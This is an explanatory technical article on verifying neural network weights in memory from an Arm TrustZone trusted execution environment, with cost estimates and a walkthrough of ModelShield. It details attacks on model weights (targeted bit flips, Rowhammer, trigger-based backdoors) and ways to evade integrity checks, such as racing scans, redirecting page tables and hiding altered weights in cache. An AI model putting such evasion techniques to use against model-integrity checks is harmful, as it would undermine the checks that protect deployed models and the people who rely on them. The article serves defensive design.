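# Checking a neural network's weights in memory at every inference from inside a trusted execution environment

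## Weights in memory, hash functions and TrustZone

A trained neural network consists mostly of numbers called weights, or parameters. A device reads the weights from memory each time it runs the network on an input, which is called an inference. If someone changes the weights between two inferences, the network still runs but returns different answers. One countermeasure is to hash the memory that holds the weights at every inference. A hash function condenses a block of data into a short, fixed-length value called a digest. The device compares this digest with a reference digest that the developer computed in advance from the untampered weights. If the two differ, the weights have changed since the developer computed the reference.

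The comparison gives little protection if an attacker can tamper with it too, so it should run inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of the processor that hardware isolates from the ordinary operating system. On phones and many small devices, the TEE is the secure world of TrustZone, a security extension from the chip designer Arm. Published systems differ in how much of the weights they check, how often they check them, and where they run the comparison.

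Much of the research on protecting models on devices aims to stop people from copying them. Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting On-Device AI Inference*, reviewed 71 works from 2019 to 2025 and found that half of the defences addressed theft of intellectual property, compared with about a quarter of the attack papers. A system that keeps weights secret may do nothing to detect changes to them.

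### Where the weights sit, and what one bit can do

A device stores its model file in flash, which keeps data when the power is off. On a phone or a single-board computer, software copies the weights into DRAM, the working memory, when it loads the model. During inference, the processor fetches them from DRAM piece by piece. A microcontroller often has no DRAM and reads the weights directly from its built-in flash.

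Larger models have to be kept in DRAM because they do not fit in the memory on the processor chip. Even DeiT-Small, an image classifier of modest size, is too big at about 83 MB. Llama 3.1 8B, a language model small enough for a phone, takes 7.5 GB with 8-bit weights, according to Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *FlexServe*. Lee, Ashok and colleagues (2025), in *Secure Machine Learning Hardware*, point out that an attacker who cannot tamper with the processor can still target the separate memory chip and the wires that lead to it. They also note that inference only reads the weights, so a corrupted bit affects every later inference until the device reloads the model. Re-checking the file in flash would not reveal the error, because that copy stays intact.

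How much harm a bit can do depends on its position. Many devices store a weight as an 8-bit integer in two's complement, a format in which the top bit counts negatively, together with a scale factor Δ. In the notation of Roy, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ROBBIN*, with bits b₇ to b₀, the value is

W = (−128·b₇ + 64·b₆ + 32·b₅ + 16·b₄ + 8·b₃ + 4·b₂ + 2·b₁ + b₀) × Δ

With a scale factor of 0.01, the stored byte 00000101, which is 5, represents a weight of 0.05. Flipping the lowest bit gives 4, a weight of 0.04, which hardly affects the network's output. Flipping the top bit gives 10000101, which is −128 + 5 = −123, a weight of −1.23. A flip of the top bit always moves the value by 128 steps in a range of only 256 values, down if the bit goes from 0 to 1 and up if it goes from 1 to 0. Floating-point weights can change even more. In the common 16-bit format, flipping the top bit of the exponent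 turns 0.05 into about 3,276.

One wrong weight among millions usually makes no difference, because networks tolerate small random noise. In a bit-flip attack, however, the attacker chooses which bits to flip, using the network's gradients (the measure of how strongly each weight affects the error) to find the few flips that do the most damage. Lee and colleagues report that 10 to 20 flips chosen this way reduced a network to random guessing. The method requires full knowledge of the model, including its weights and storage format, which is easy to obtain if the developer has published the model. In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) measured accuracy drops of 56% to 80% on five image classifiers after a single flip in graphics memory, with the memory's error correction switched off.

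An attacker can also do damage that is less visible than a large loss of accuracy. Roy and colleagues choose bit flips that make the network misclassify images containing a particular trigger pattern while keeping most of its accuracy on other images. A test with ordinary inputs would probably miss this attack, which is a good reason to check the stored bits as well as the network's answers.

### Three attackers

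People reach the weights in quite different ways, and a check that stops one of them may be useless against another.

The software attacker has taken over the ordinary operating system, for example through a kernel bug. According to Wu and colleagues, the Linux kernel has 40 million lines of code and 9,756 reported vulnerabilities. They assume that someone with kernel privileges can read or modify any ordinary memory page. Such an attacker doesn't need to limit how many bits they flip. They can replace the whole model, overwrite a reference digest stored next to it, or restore the original weights just before a check and remove them again in the check-to-use gap, the time between verifying data and using it.

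The Rowhammer attacker has far less power: they run an ordinary program on the same machine and have no permission to write to the weights. They exploit a defect of DRAM, which stores each bit as a charge in a tiny capacitor and has to refresh that charge, typically every 64 milliseconds. Repeatedly activating one row of cells makes the charge in neighbouring rows leak faster. If enough leaks away before the next refresh, a bit flips. Lin and colleagues report that the number of activations needed has fallen from 139,000 in the older DDR3 memory to 10,000 in DDR4 and 4,800 in LPDDR4, the low-power kind used in phones. Manufacturers responded with memory that refreshes the neighbours of heavily used rows, but researchers then found access patterns that evade this.

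But Rowhammer is imprecise and slow. According to Roy and colleagues, only about 0.05% of cells are vulnerable, and their locations differ from chip to chip. The attacker has to map these cells in advance and then get the victim's weights stored in them, and other bits flip along with the intended ones. In one experiment that Lee and colleagues describe, about 20 flips took up to 100 seconds, long enough for many inferences on most devices.

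An attacker with physical access to the device can flip bits in DRAM with electromagnetic pulses or lasers, or alter data in transit with a probe on the wires between memory and processor. Causing errors by physical means is called fault injection, and it also works on the processor. Briefly disturbing the processor's supply voltage or clock makes it miscalculate or skip an instruction. Lee and colleagues cite an experiment in which glitches in 0.1% of clock cycles significantly degraded a network's accuracy, even though the attacker knew nothing about the model. Such glitches leave the weights in memory and their digest correct.

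Designers of TEE software disagree about which physical attacks they should defend against. Wu and colleagues exclude all physical attacks. The *Generic Threat Model* for Trusted Firmware-A, the open-source firmware that starts the secure world on many Arm processors, covers an attacker who taps external memory buses with common equipment but not one who rewires the chip.

### Checksums, hashes and tags

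The simplest way to detect a change is a checksum, such as the sum of all the bytes, truncated to 32 bits. Any single flipped bit changes the sum, and so does nearly every random error of several bits. But an attacker who chooses which bits to flip can easily evade the check. If they flip the top bit of one weight from 0 to 1 and the top bit of another from 1 to 0, the sum stays the same, although both weights have moved by 128 steps. Cyclic redundancy checks, which are used in networks and storage, catch more kinds of accidental error, but they contain no secret and are linear, so an attacker can calculate which other bits to change to restore the original value.

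A cryptographic hash function reduces the weights to a short digest that an attacker cannot feasibly preserve while altering them. SHA-256, a US government standard, cuts the data into 64-byte blocks and mixes them one after another into a running state of 256 bits, with 64 rounds per block. The final state is the digest, which is 32 bytes long whatever the size of the input. Changing one input bit changes about half of the digest's bits in a way nobody knows how to control. To alter the weights and keep the same digest, an attacker would have to try on the order of 2²⁵⁶ variants (somewhat fewer for very long inputs, but still far more than any computer could try). Each block's computation depends on the result of the one before, so the work for a single digest cannot be split across processor cores. That work grows in proportion to the size of the weights, from about 1.3 million blocks for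 DeiT-Small to 117 million for Llama 3.1 8B. A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so a "per-inference" check requires far more hashing if it runs once per token than if it runs once per request.

A hash function uses no secret key, so anyone can compute the SHA-256 digest of any data. A software attacker who can overwrite the stored reference digest can therefore change the weights, hash them and store the new digest, and the check will pass. To prevent this, the device can keep the reference digest where the attacker cannot write, which takes only 32 bytes of protected storage. Alternatively, it can use an authentication tag, a short check value that depends on a secret key as well as on the data. HMAC, a common construction, builds such a tag from an ordinary hash function. If the key is kept inside the TEE, the tag can be stored in ordinary memory,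 because nobody without the key can make a valid tag for altered weights. The attacker can still restore an older version of the model with its old tag, unless the tag also covers a version number stored by the TEE.

The location of the digest matters much less if Rowhammer is the only threat. An attacker who can flip only a few bits, some of them unintended, cannot realistically turn one SHA-256 digest into another. Damaging the stored digest would only raise a false alarm.

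### TrustZone on phones and single-board computers

TrustZone divides an application processor, the type that runs Linux or Android, into two worlds. The normal world runs the ordinary operating system and its applications, and the secure world runs a second, much smaller software stack. According to Wu and colleagues, the normal world cannot access secure memory or secure devices, but the secure world can access everything. Code in the secure world can therefore read weights in normal-world memory, which makes it possible to check them from outside the normal world.

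TrustZone separates secure from non-secure memory accesses in hardware. According to a 2016 explanation on a Linaro mailing list, each read or write carries a bit that marks it as secure or non-secure, and the component that receives the request determines how to handle it. For DRAM, a controller between the processor and memory refuses non-secure requests to addresses set aside as secure. Because the controller checks the address requested, it does not block a Rowhammer program, which requests only addresses it is allowed to use.

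Switching the processor between worlds requires a special instruction, the Secure Monitor Call. It hands control to the secure monitor, a small piece of code that performs the switch. According to Arm's *Architecting more secure world with isolation and virtualization*, this code runs in a dedicated monitor mode on Armv7 processors and at the highest privilege level, EL3, on Armv8.

A trusted operating system runs below the monitor. Researchers often use OP-TEE, which began as a proprietary product at ST-Ericsson and became open source in June 2014. It runs alongside Linux and hosts trusted applications, small programs that each do one protected job, such as storing keys or, here, hashing weights. The monitor, the trusted operating system and the trusted applications all belong to the trusted computing base (TCB), the code and hardware that must work correctly for the protection to hold.

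According to OP-TEE's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the Linux kernel schedules OP-TEE, which has no scheduler of its own, and a trusted application cannot start additional threads. A software attacker who controls the kernel can therefore skip the weight check, so the design must ensure that somebody notices when it doesn't run. The thread limit means that hashing inside one application uses only one core, however many the chip has.

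OP-TEE's *Security scope* also treats the memory assigned to OP-TEE as trusted. That is reasonable against a compromised Linux kernel, but it is only an assumption if the attacker uses Rowhammer or a laser.

Not every board that runs OP-TEE provides the isolation. The Raspberry Pi 3, which is cheap and popular for prototypes, has a processor with the TrustZone modes but lacks the hardware to protect secure memory, and OP-TEE's *Raspberry Pi 3* page carries a warning that the port is not secure. Experiments on that board can show that a design works and roughly how much overhead it adds, but not that it withstands a software attacker.

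### TrustZone on microcontrollers

Arm's microcontrollers have a version of TrustZone with the same purpose but a different mechanism. According to Arm's slides (2016), every address is either secure or non-secure, and the processor itself handles the transitions, without a secure monitor, to keep response times short. Microchip also lists a Non-Secure Callable region, which holds the entry points through which non-secure code may call secure functions. The chip always starts in the secure state.

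Two units determine which memory regions are secure. In the chips that Nordic Semiconductor's *TrustZone security* datasheet covers, the manufacturer fixes one unit in hardware, and the developer can configure regions in the other. The developer can therefore put the weights in a non-secure region of the microcontroller's flash, where the ordinary application reads them for inference, and keep the hashing code and the reference digest in a secure region. Physical fault injection is a concern because these devices are often in places where anyone can pick them up, while Rowhammer hardly matters on a chip without DRAM.

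### Too little secure memory

A network's weights usually do not fit in secure memory. If they did, developers could store them there instead of checking them, because normal-world software cannot write to secure memory. One OP-TEE configuration reserves 32 MB of DRAM, and all trusted applications share 30 MB of it. Developers can reserve more, but TrustZone protects only a limited number of physically contiguous regions (Wu and colleagues give eight as an example), and device makers normally fix the size of these regions when the device starts.

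Wilson, Al Nahian and colleagues (2026), in *TEE-X*, tried to run DeiT-Small entirely in the secure world of an Nvidia board. They shrank the model from 83 MB to 3.5 MB, which lowered its accuracy on a simple image benchmark by 0.8 percentage points. The compressed model took 1.08 seconds per inference, close to the 1.02 seconds the uncompressed model took on the board's graphics processor. The full model also ran in the TEE without their optimisations, but took 4.43 seconds. Even in the compressed design, the host application first loads the weights into normal-world memory and passes the trusted application a pointer to them.

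Running language models in TrustZone's secure world is harder but still possible. Wu and colleagues needed 6.44 seconds to clear a contiguous 8 GB block on a board with 16 GB of memory, half of it in use, compared with 0.56 seconds for an ordinary allocation. Keeping the block permanently reserved cut the throughput of a database running alongside by 43%. Existing phones also leave the neural accelerator in the normal world. Processing a 128-token prompt with Llama 3.1 8B took 1.94 seconds on the accelerator and 30.06 seconds on the secure world's processor cores. Developers who want to use the accelerator therefore have a reason to leave the weights in normal-world memory, where it can read them.

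Wu and colleagues responded with FlexServe, which uses a small trusted hypervisor to withdraw individual memory pages from the normal world on demand, so the pages need not be contiguous. This removes much of the shortage but adds the hypervisor to the trusted computing base. FlexServe keeps a compromised kernel from writing to the weights, but they are still stored in ordinary DRAM cells, which may lose their charge when a program hammers the adjacent rows.

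## One check from start to finish on a TrustZone board

Researchers have long used the secure world to look for malware in the normal world's operating system. A program in the secure world hashes the kernel's memory and compares the digest with one from a clean kernel. *PDRIMA* (Mao and Chang, 2025) reports that Samsung's Knox security software does this periodically on phones. The same procedure can check a network's weights, and experiments on kernels give a rough idea of the overhead.

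### A kernel check on a Raspberry Pi

Abidi, Kumar and Sen timed such a check on a Raspberry Pi 3B in *Practical Attestation for Edge Devices Running Compute Heavy Machine Learning Applications* (2021). The board ran Linux in the normal world and OP-TEE in the secure world. In the conventional procedure, the developer hashes the clean kernel before deployment and stores the digest in secure memory. At each check, the secure world takes control of the processor, hashes the entire kernel and compares the result with the stored digest. Hashing the 8.5 MB kernel took about 2 seconds, during which no application could run.

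Hashing the full kernel before every inference is too slow for the intended applications. The three test programs measured air pollution from a vehicle, controlled a traffic signal and recognised faces at a door. Without any checks, they took between 0.53 and 1.36 seconds per inference. With the hash, each inference would take two and a half to five times as long.

Their alternative, PracAttest, divides the kernel into 2,130 segments of 4 KB and stores a reference digest for each, which takes 66 KB of secure memory instead of 32 bytes. At each check, the secure world hashes one randomly chosen segment, then waits a random time before the next check. The maximum wait grows with processor load, up to a tenth of the application's normal inference time. Most of the hashing therefore happens while the device is idle, and inference took only 2% to 6% longer.

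Checking about three quarters of the segments this way took 12 to 15 seconds. For the two busier applications, this was 50 to 80 times faster than an earlier system called Shadow-Box, which often missed the idle moments. It was still much slower than hashing the whole kernel without interruption, which took 2 seconds.

Sampling can also miss a change. Suppose that k of n segments contain altered bytes and the secure world checks l different segments. If the altered bytes stay where they are, the probability of missing all of them is

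P = C(n − k, l) / C(n, l)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. For malware that moves to other segments between checks, Abidi and colleagues use

P = ((n − k) / n)^l

With one altered segment and three quarters of the kernel checked, the first formula gives a 25% chance of missing the change and the second gives 47%. (The paper lists the chance of detection in the first case as 0.9, but its formula gives 0.75.) With ten altered segments, the chance of a miss is less than one in a million under the first formula and about one in 1,800 under the second.

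Random sampling therefore works better against malware that occupies many segments than against a bit-flip attack. An attacker who flips 20 bits in DeiT-Small, the 83 MB image classifier, alters at most 20 of its roughly 20,000 segments. A device that checked one random segment per inference would take about 1,000 inferences on average to find an altered segment.

PracAttest covers only the kernel. A Linux kernel module checks the application's files from the normal world, but nothing checks the copy of the weights in memory. The Raspberry Pi 3 cannot protect its secure memory, so only the timings are informative.

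### The same steps for weights

Adapted to weights, a full check has seven steps:

1. The developer loads the model on a clean device with the same processor and software, and hashes the weights as they lie in memory after loading. The result is the reference digest.
2. The developer signs the reference digest and sends it to the device. The secure world verifies the signature and keeps the digest where the normal world cannot write.
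3. When the device starts, it sets aside a block of ordinary memory for the weights, and the secure world records the block's physical address and length.
4. At each inference, the application asks the normal-world kernel to call the secure world.
5. The secure world hashes the whole block.
6. It compares the digest with the reference.
7. If the two match, the secure world releases the network's result. Otherwise it withholds the result.

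The secure world can hash the weights either before the network runs or afterwards, before releasing the result. Either way, an attacker may still change a weight after the secure world has hashed it.

Mao and Chang have built most of the first two steps, but their prototype on a Raspberry Pi 3B+ measures OP-TEE's own kernel and trusted applications rather than normal-world memory. A trusted third party lists each component's identifier, expected digest and minimum version number, signs the list and builds it into the secure-world software, which the device verifies when it starts. The secure world checks the signature before copying the list into its own memory. A model's weights could be another entry in such a list. The list is safe in secure-world memory unless someone breaks into the secure world, and Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report in *SCRUTINIZER* that attackers have been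 exploiting more TrustZone vulnerabilities recently.

A match shows only that the weights are the same as when the developer made the reference. If someone planted a hidden behaviour during training, or altered the weights before the developer hashed them, every later check will pass. Abidi and colleagues argue that checking software on the device is likewise useful only if somebody has examined it before deployment. They used an analysis tool called JOANA to look for forbidden data flows in their three applications. Developers have no comparable tool to establish that trained weights are free of hidden behaviours.

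A compromised kernel can skip the call to the secure world. *SATIN* (Wan, Sun and colleagues, 2019), which checks the normal-world kernel, avoids this weakness with a timer that only the secure world can set. When the timer runs out, the hardware switches a processor core to the secure world, even if the kernel never makes the call. This guarantees regular checks, but they are not tied to when the network runs.

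The secure world also cannot easily withhold the result, because the normal world computes it. A compromised kernel already has the result and can pass it on whatever the check finds. The secure world can prevent this only if it controls something the recipient needs. For example, it could sign each result with a secret key, and a server could reject results without a valid signature. Skipped checks would then show up as missing signatures. On some devices, the secure world could instead control the door lock or motor that acts on the result. But a software attacker might still submit a false result for signing, since hashing the weights doesn't verify the computation.

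### What a check costs

The time for one check is

T = S/B + t

where S is the number of bytes hashed, B is the hashing rate in bytes per second and t is the time for switching between worlds.

Mao and Chang hashed 305 KB of OP-TEE's kernel in 20 milliseconds, or 15.25 MB per second. At that rate, hashing DeiT-Small's 83 MB of weights would take about 5.4 seconds. Wan and colleagues measured 2.4 to 3.6 microseconds for a switch into the secure world on Arm's Juno development board, roughly the time needed to hash 50 bytes. The switching time t therefore adds very little to a check of several megabytes, as long as the trusted application that does the hashing stays loaded. Loading even a 51 KB application took 63 milliseconds on Mao and Chang's board.

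The hashing rate varies a good deal between experiments:

| Measurement | Rate | DeiT-Small, compressed (3.5 MB) | DeiT-Small (83 MB) | Llama 3.1 8B (7.5 GB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abidi and colleagues, Raspberry Pi 3B | 4.25 MB/s | 0.8 s | 20 s | 29 min |
| Mao and Chang, Raspberry Pi 3B+ | 15 MB/s | 0.2 s | 5.4 s | 8 min |
| Wan and colleagues, Cortex-A53 core, simple hash | 93 MB/s | 0.04 s | 0.9 s | 80 s |
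| Wan and colleagues, Cortex-A57 core, simple hash | 149 MB/s | 0.02 s | 0.6 s | 50 s |

Each time is the model's size divided by the measured rate, assuming that the rate stays the same for larger blocks. The language model would not fit in the 1 GB of memory on a Raspberry Pi 3.

The two Raspberry Pi boards are very similar, yet their rates differ almost fourfold. One possible reason is that Abidi and colleagues' secure world read the kernel without using the cache, which would make reading much slower. Wan and colleagues' higher rates come from djb2, a simple hash function that, like a checksum, does not protect against deliberately chosen changes. Many newer Arm processors have SHA-256 instructions, which the Raspberry Pi 3 lacks, and can hash much faster than the boards in the table.

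The formula also gives the largest model that a device can check in the time available. At 15 MB per second, a device with a tenth of a second per inference for the check can hash about 1.5 MB, less than half the size of DeiT-Small even after compression. On this class of hardware, hashing a whole language model is impractical once per request, let alone once per token.

### When the digests differ

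A mismatch doesn't show which byte changed, who changed it or whether the network's answers are worse. The developer has to decide in advance what the device should do when one occurs.

Stopping is the safest response if a wrong answer would be worse than none. A face-recognition lock can keep the door closed. A traffic signal cannot just switch off, but it could go back to a fixed timetable.

Reloading the weights from flash repairs a bit flip in DRAM. The device has to hash the new copy before using it, in case someone has altered the file as well. A separate digest for each 4 KB segment makes this much quicker, because the device can find the damaged segment and reload only that.

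A device can also fall back on a smaller, less accurate model in secure memory, such as the 3.5 MB version of DeiT-Small that Wilson and colleagues ran there.

In Mao and Chang's system, a policy determines whether a mismatch blocks the operation or only raises an alert. In either case, the secure world adds an entry to a log. Each entry contains the digest of the previous one, so deleting or changing an entry breaks the chain.

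A device can also report the mismatch to a server, but the report must pass through the normal world's network software, which a compromised kernel controls. In Abidi and colleagues' design, the server sends a fresh random number with each request, and the secure world includes it in an encrypted answer, so the attacker cannot replay an old one. If no answer arrives, the server treats the device as compromised. A poor network connection would look like an attack, so an operator would probably want to allow a few missed answers before treating the device as compromised.

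All of these responses give an attacker a new way to disrupt the device. Ruining a network's accuracy with Rowhammer requires a careful choice of bits, but any single flip in the block changes the digest, so the attacker needs no knowledge of the model. In the experiment described earlier, about 20 flips took up to 100 seconds, or roughly five seconds each. If the device spends several seconds reloading and hashing the weights after each flip, it will get little work done.

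Moving the weights to different memory rows after a mismatch would help, because the attacker would have to find vulnerable cells again. The secure world would need a second memory block with its own recorded address. A fallback model also limits the damage if the attacker cannot flip bits in its memory too. Mao and Chang exclude denial of service from their threat model. This exclusion makes little difference for a software attacker, because someone who controls the kernel can stop the network without triggering the check.

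### The right bytes at the right address

Many inference runtimes, the software libraries that run a trained network, rearrange the weights when they load a model. They may interleave rows of a matrix so that the processor can fetch them together, add padding, or convert the numbers to another format. The bytes in memory then differ from those in the model file and have a different digest, so the developer has to hash the weights after loading.

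The arrangement can also depend on the runtime's version and the type of processor. A developer who updates the runtime without making a new reference digest may cause a false alarm on every device. The developer can avoid this by keeping a separate reference digest for each combination of model, runtime and processor, or by switching off the rearrangement and accepting slower inference. Some runtimes keep the original weights in memory next to the rearranged ones, so the check must cover the copy the network reads. It must also leave out any working data stored between the weights, because that data changes with every input.

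A software attacker can exploit a check that relies on the normal world for the location of the weights. Mao and Chang assume that such an attacker can alter any parameter in the memory the two worlds share. If the secure world hashes whatever buffer the caller specifies, the attacker can keep an intact copy of the weights and submit its address each time, while the network runs on altered ones. The secure world should therefore use only the address and length it recorded at start-up. The address must be physical, because the kernel controls which physical memory a program's virtual addresses refer to.

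The kernel does this through page tables, which translate virtual addresses into physical ones. Even with a fixed block, a compromised kernel could redirect the runtime to altered weights elsewhere and leave the block untouched. To prevent this, the secure world has to inspect the runtime's page tables and stop the kernel from changing them afterwards. Both steps add code to the trusted computing base. *CacheKit* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues) describes control over page tables and control over sensitive instructions as the two basic elements of protecting a kernel's integrity. The fixed block is enough against an attacker who can only flip bits in the weights.

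### Two cached copies of one address

Processors keep copies of recently used data in caches, which are small, fast memories on the chip. On a TrustZone processor, each cache line carries a bit that shows which world it belongs to. Intel's *Arria® 10 Hard Processor System Technical Reference Manual* (2025) describes the bit as a 33rd address bit and confirms that the cache can hold secure and non-secure lines at the same time. The processor therefore doesn't have to empty the cache when it switches worlds, but the two worlds can end up with different copies of the data at the same physical address.

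Zhang and colleagues demonstrated the consequences in 2016 on a board with a Cortex-A8 processor. Their secure-world code could read the normal world's DRAM but not its cache lines. They wrote a rootkit (malware that hides from detection tools) that existed only in the normal world's cache, and a memory scanner in the secure world did not find it. An attacker who controls the kernel could in principle hide altered weights the same way, while the secure world hashes the intact ones in DRAM. The processor could lock at most 224 KB of cache, which is too little for most models but enough for a few altered weights.

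The opposite problem can occur without malware in the cache. If the secure world has recently hashed a small model, the weights may still be in its cache lines. If a Rowhammer attack then flips a bit in DRAM, the next check may read the old cached copy and miss the change.

Flushing the cache before each check deals with both problems. A flush writes modified lines back to DRAM and empties the cache, so the next read comes from DRAM. Zhang and colleagues found that a flush from the secure world covers both worlds' lines, while one from the normal world covers only the normal world's lines. Their rootkit was tied to addresses with no memory behind them, so a flush destroyed it and left nothing to inspect. That would be enough for a weight check, because the altered weights would be gone too. Flushing makes the next inference somewhat slower, since the processor has to fetch everything from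 DRAM again.

Another remedy is to stop the normal world from locking data in the cache. On the Cortex-A8, the secure world can do this by clearing a single configuration bit. But some programs legitimately lock cache lines, usually to get predictable timing. *CacheLight* (Gutierrez, Zhao and colleagues, 2018) therefore lets the normal world send lock requests to the secure world, which can inspect the data first and refuse the request.

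It is unclear how many current processors have this problem. Zhang and colleagues tested only the Cortex-A8 and could not access the secure world on popular phones. On newer Armv8-A processors, a bit in the page table determines whether the secure world reads an address as secure or non-secure, according to a post on the seL4 mailing list titled *seL4 + TrustZone*. Code that maps the weights as non-secure should therefore read the same cache lines as the normal world. A developer can test this on the actual chip by changing a weight from the normal world and checking whether the digest changes.

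### Changes during the scan

Hashing the weights takes time, and the memory can change while the secure world scans it. An attacker can alter the first half of the weights after the scan has passed it, then restore the second half just before the scan reaches it. The digest will match even though the weights were never all intact at the same time.

If only one core enters the secure world for the scan, malware on the other cores can keep running. It can detect the missing core, which suggests that a scan has begun, and restore the original bytes before the scan reads them. The secure world can prevent this by stopping every core during the scan, but Wan and colleagues consider that impractical on phones, where even music playback would stutter.

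Wan and colleagues measured this race on the Juno board. In the worst case, the attacker took 2 milliseconds to notice the scan and about 6.1 milliseconds to restore eight altered bytes. In those 8.1 milliseconds, the secure world could hash 1.2 MB of an 11.9 MB kernel. An attacker whose changes lay in the other 90% would restore the original bytes before the scan reached them.

SATIN makes each scan too short for the attacker to react. It divides the kernel into 19 areas, the largest of which is 0.88 MB, and scans one area at a time. It chooses the area, the core and the starting time at random, and blocks interrupts until the scan is finished. In the test, the malware tried to restore the system call it had modified whenever it detected a scan. SATIN went through the whole kernel ten times and found the modification every time. One pass took about 152 seconds, and SATIN slowed normal-world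 benchmarks by less than 1% on average.

A cryptographic hash would require much smaller areas. At Mao and Chang's rate, the secure world can hash only about 124 KB in 8.1 milliseconds, so DeiT-Small would need around 670 areas. The rate and the 8.1-millisecond figure come from different boards, so this is only a rough estimate. More importantly, SATIN detects changes that stay in place for minutes. It doesn't check all the weights at any one inference, so it could miss an attacker who alters them briefly for a single important input.

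In *ICORe*, Zhang, Cho and colleagues instead keep some cores in the secure world from the moment the device starts, and these cores scan the kernel continuously. An attacker therefore can't detect a scan by watching for a core to disappear suddenly. At 15 MB per second, one such core could scan DeiT-Small every 5.4 seconds, but the normal world would permanently lose the use of that core.

The remaining options for checking all the weights at every inference are to stop the other cores during the scan or to block writes to the weights until it ends. A Rowhammer attacker is much less of a concern here because they cannot restore flipped bits on demand.

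### Updates, rollback and learning on the device

Each new version of a model needs a new reference digest. If the device installs the weights and the digest at different times, any check in between will fail. The secure world should therefore suspend inference during an update, verify the signature on the new digest, hash the new weights and only then replace the old reference.

In Mao and Chang's design, the reference list is part of the secure-world software, so every change to it requires a new software image. That is reasonable for trusted applications, which rarely change. A developer who updates a model every week would probably prefer to send the signed digest separately.

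Separate delivery makes rollback easier, because the digest of an old model still has a valid signature. The old model may have a weakness that the developer has since corrected. Mao and Chang's minimum version numbers prevent rollback for trusted applications, and a model's digest could carry a version number too. The secure world would then reject any digest older than the newest version it has installed.

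It also has to keep that version number when the power is off. OP-TEE accesses the file system through a helper program in the normal world, and Mao and Chang assume that the attacker can replace or delete the files it stores. If the version number were in an ordinary file, the attacker could restore an old copy of that file along with the old model. The version number is better kept in the small replay-protected area that many flash chips have.

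Some devices continue to train their model after deployment, for example to adapt a keyboard to its user. This changes the weights legitimately, so they no longer match a digest made in advance. If the training runs in the normal world, the secure world cannot safely accept a new digest after each training step, because a compromised kernel could submit altered weights in the same way. The training could run in the secure world, but it would be slow there and need a lot of protected memory. It is more practical to leave the original weights unchanged and store what the device learns in a small, separate set of weights. The secure world can then check the original weights against a fixed reference and keep the learned ones in secure memory if they are small enough.

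## ModelShield: hashing all the weights after every inference

Hashing a whole network on a Raspberry Pi can take longer than running it. A graphics processor (GPU) can split the work among thousands of small cores. *ModelShield* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2021) uses a GPU to check all of a network's weights at every inference, and its fastest version slowed three image classifiers by less than 2%. ModelShield doesn't use a TEE, so the check runs as an ordinary program and the reference digests are stored in ordinary memory with the weights.

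ModelShield is intended for cloud servers where several customers' programs share the hardware and one of them may use Rowhammer against another customer's network. It extends PyTorch, a widely used neural network library, and a programmer can add the check with one line of Python. Before deployment, ModelShield computes a reference digest for each layer. After each inference, it hashes every layer again and compares the digests before the server returns the result. If a digest differs, ModelShield can reload the correct weights.

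Guo and colleagues tested ModelShield with published attack code that picks the most damaging bits and flips them in software rather than by hammering real memory. Without a defence, 50 flips were enough to reduce the classifiers to random guessing. An earlier defence, which trains the network to keep its weights away from zero, preserved accuracy up to about 20 flips on ResNet-20, 30 on MobileNetV2 and 60 on VGG-11, after which accuracy dropped quickly. With ModelShield, accuracy did not drop. This is expected, because any flip changes a digest and the attack code did not try to evade the check.

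### Checking after the network has run

A check before the inference can't detect a bit that flips while the network runs. VGG-11 took about 21 milliseconds per image, and a flip in that time would affect the answer even though the check had passed. Unless someone has restored the bit, it is still flipped after the inference and a check then can detect it, so each check covers the whole period since the previous one.

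On a busy server, the check after one inference is also the check before the next. Checking after an inference differs from checking before it mainly in that the server holds back each result until the following check has passed.

Because ModelShield hashes the weights after inference, a mismatch means the server has to reload the weights, run the network again and repeat the check. A bit may also flip after the network has read a layer but before ModelShield hashes it, which raises an alarm about a correct result.

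With a language model, one check at the end of a request would cover every token, but the server would have to hold back the whole answer until the check passed instead of sending it token by token. Checking before releasing each token would avoid that wait, but it would require hashing the model hundreds of times for a long answer.

### What each hash costs

Guo and colleagues timed the check on an Nvidia 1080 Ti graphics card with 8-bit weights and one input image. They tried SHA-256 and xxHash, a fast hash function that is not cryptographic and produces a 64-bit digest. The percentages compare each check with the inference alone:

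| Network | Weights in largest layer | Inference | SHA-256 | xxHash | xxHash with tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 36,864 | 17.10 ms | 28.72 ms (168%) | 0.92 ms (5.4%) | 0.02 ms (0.1%) |
| MobileNetV2 | 1,280,000 | 19.51 ms | 74.29 ms (381%) | 12.52 ms (64%) | 0.19 ms (1.0%) |
| VGG-11 | 2,359,296 | 21.03 ms | 164.20 ms (781%) | 22.12 ms (105%) | 0.37 ms (1.8%) |

(For MobileNetV2 with the tree, the paper prints 0.10%, but 0.19 ms is about 1% of 19.51 ms.)

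With SHA-256, a request to VGG-11 takes about 185 ms instead of 21 ms. The GPU hashes different layers at the same time, but each step in hashing a layer depends on the one before, so one thread has to hash all of the largest layer. A GPU is fast only when thousands of threads work together. If each weight occupies one byte, that one thread hashes about 14 MB per second, roughly the rate Mao and Chang measured on a Raspberry Pi.

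VGG-11's largest layer has 64 times as many weights as ResNet-20's, but SHA-256 takes less than six times as long. Because the times are not proportional to the size of the largest layer, extrapolating from them to a much larger network would be risky.

The overhead also depends on how many inputs the network processes at once. A server that runs 32 images as one batch needs only one check for all of them, because they use the same weights. The percentages in the table are therefore close to the worst case for these networks.

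### Splitting a layer among threads

The tree in the last column removes most of the waiting. ModelShield divides a layer into chunks and hashes each chunk in a separate thread. Another thread then hashes the resulting digests into one digest for the layer, which ModelShield compares with the reference. The developer has to compute the reference digest the same way, because the tree's digest differs from an ordinary hash of the layer.

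Suppose that a layer has n blocks, that there are c chunks, and that combining two blocks into one takes time t. The total time is

L = (n/c − 1)·t + (c − 1)·t

The first term is the time for hashing the chunks, which all threads do simultaneously. The second is the time for hashing the c digests. Using more chunks gives each thread less to hash but lengthens the final step. Setting the derivative with respect to c to zero gives −n/c² + 1 = 0, so the total is smallest at c = √n.

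VGG-11's largest layer fills 36,864 SHA-256 blocks of 64 bytes, again assuming one byte per weight. A single thread needs 36,863 steps to hash them. The square root of 36,864 is 192, so the best division is 192 chunks of 192 blocks each. Hashing the chunks in parallel takes 191 steps and the final hash takes another 191, for a total of 382, about 96 times fewer than with a single thread.

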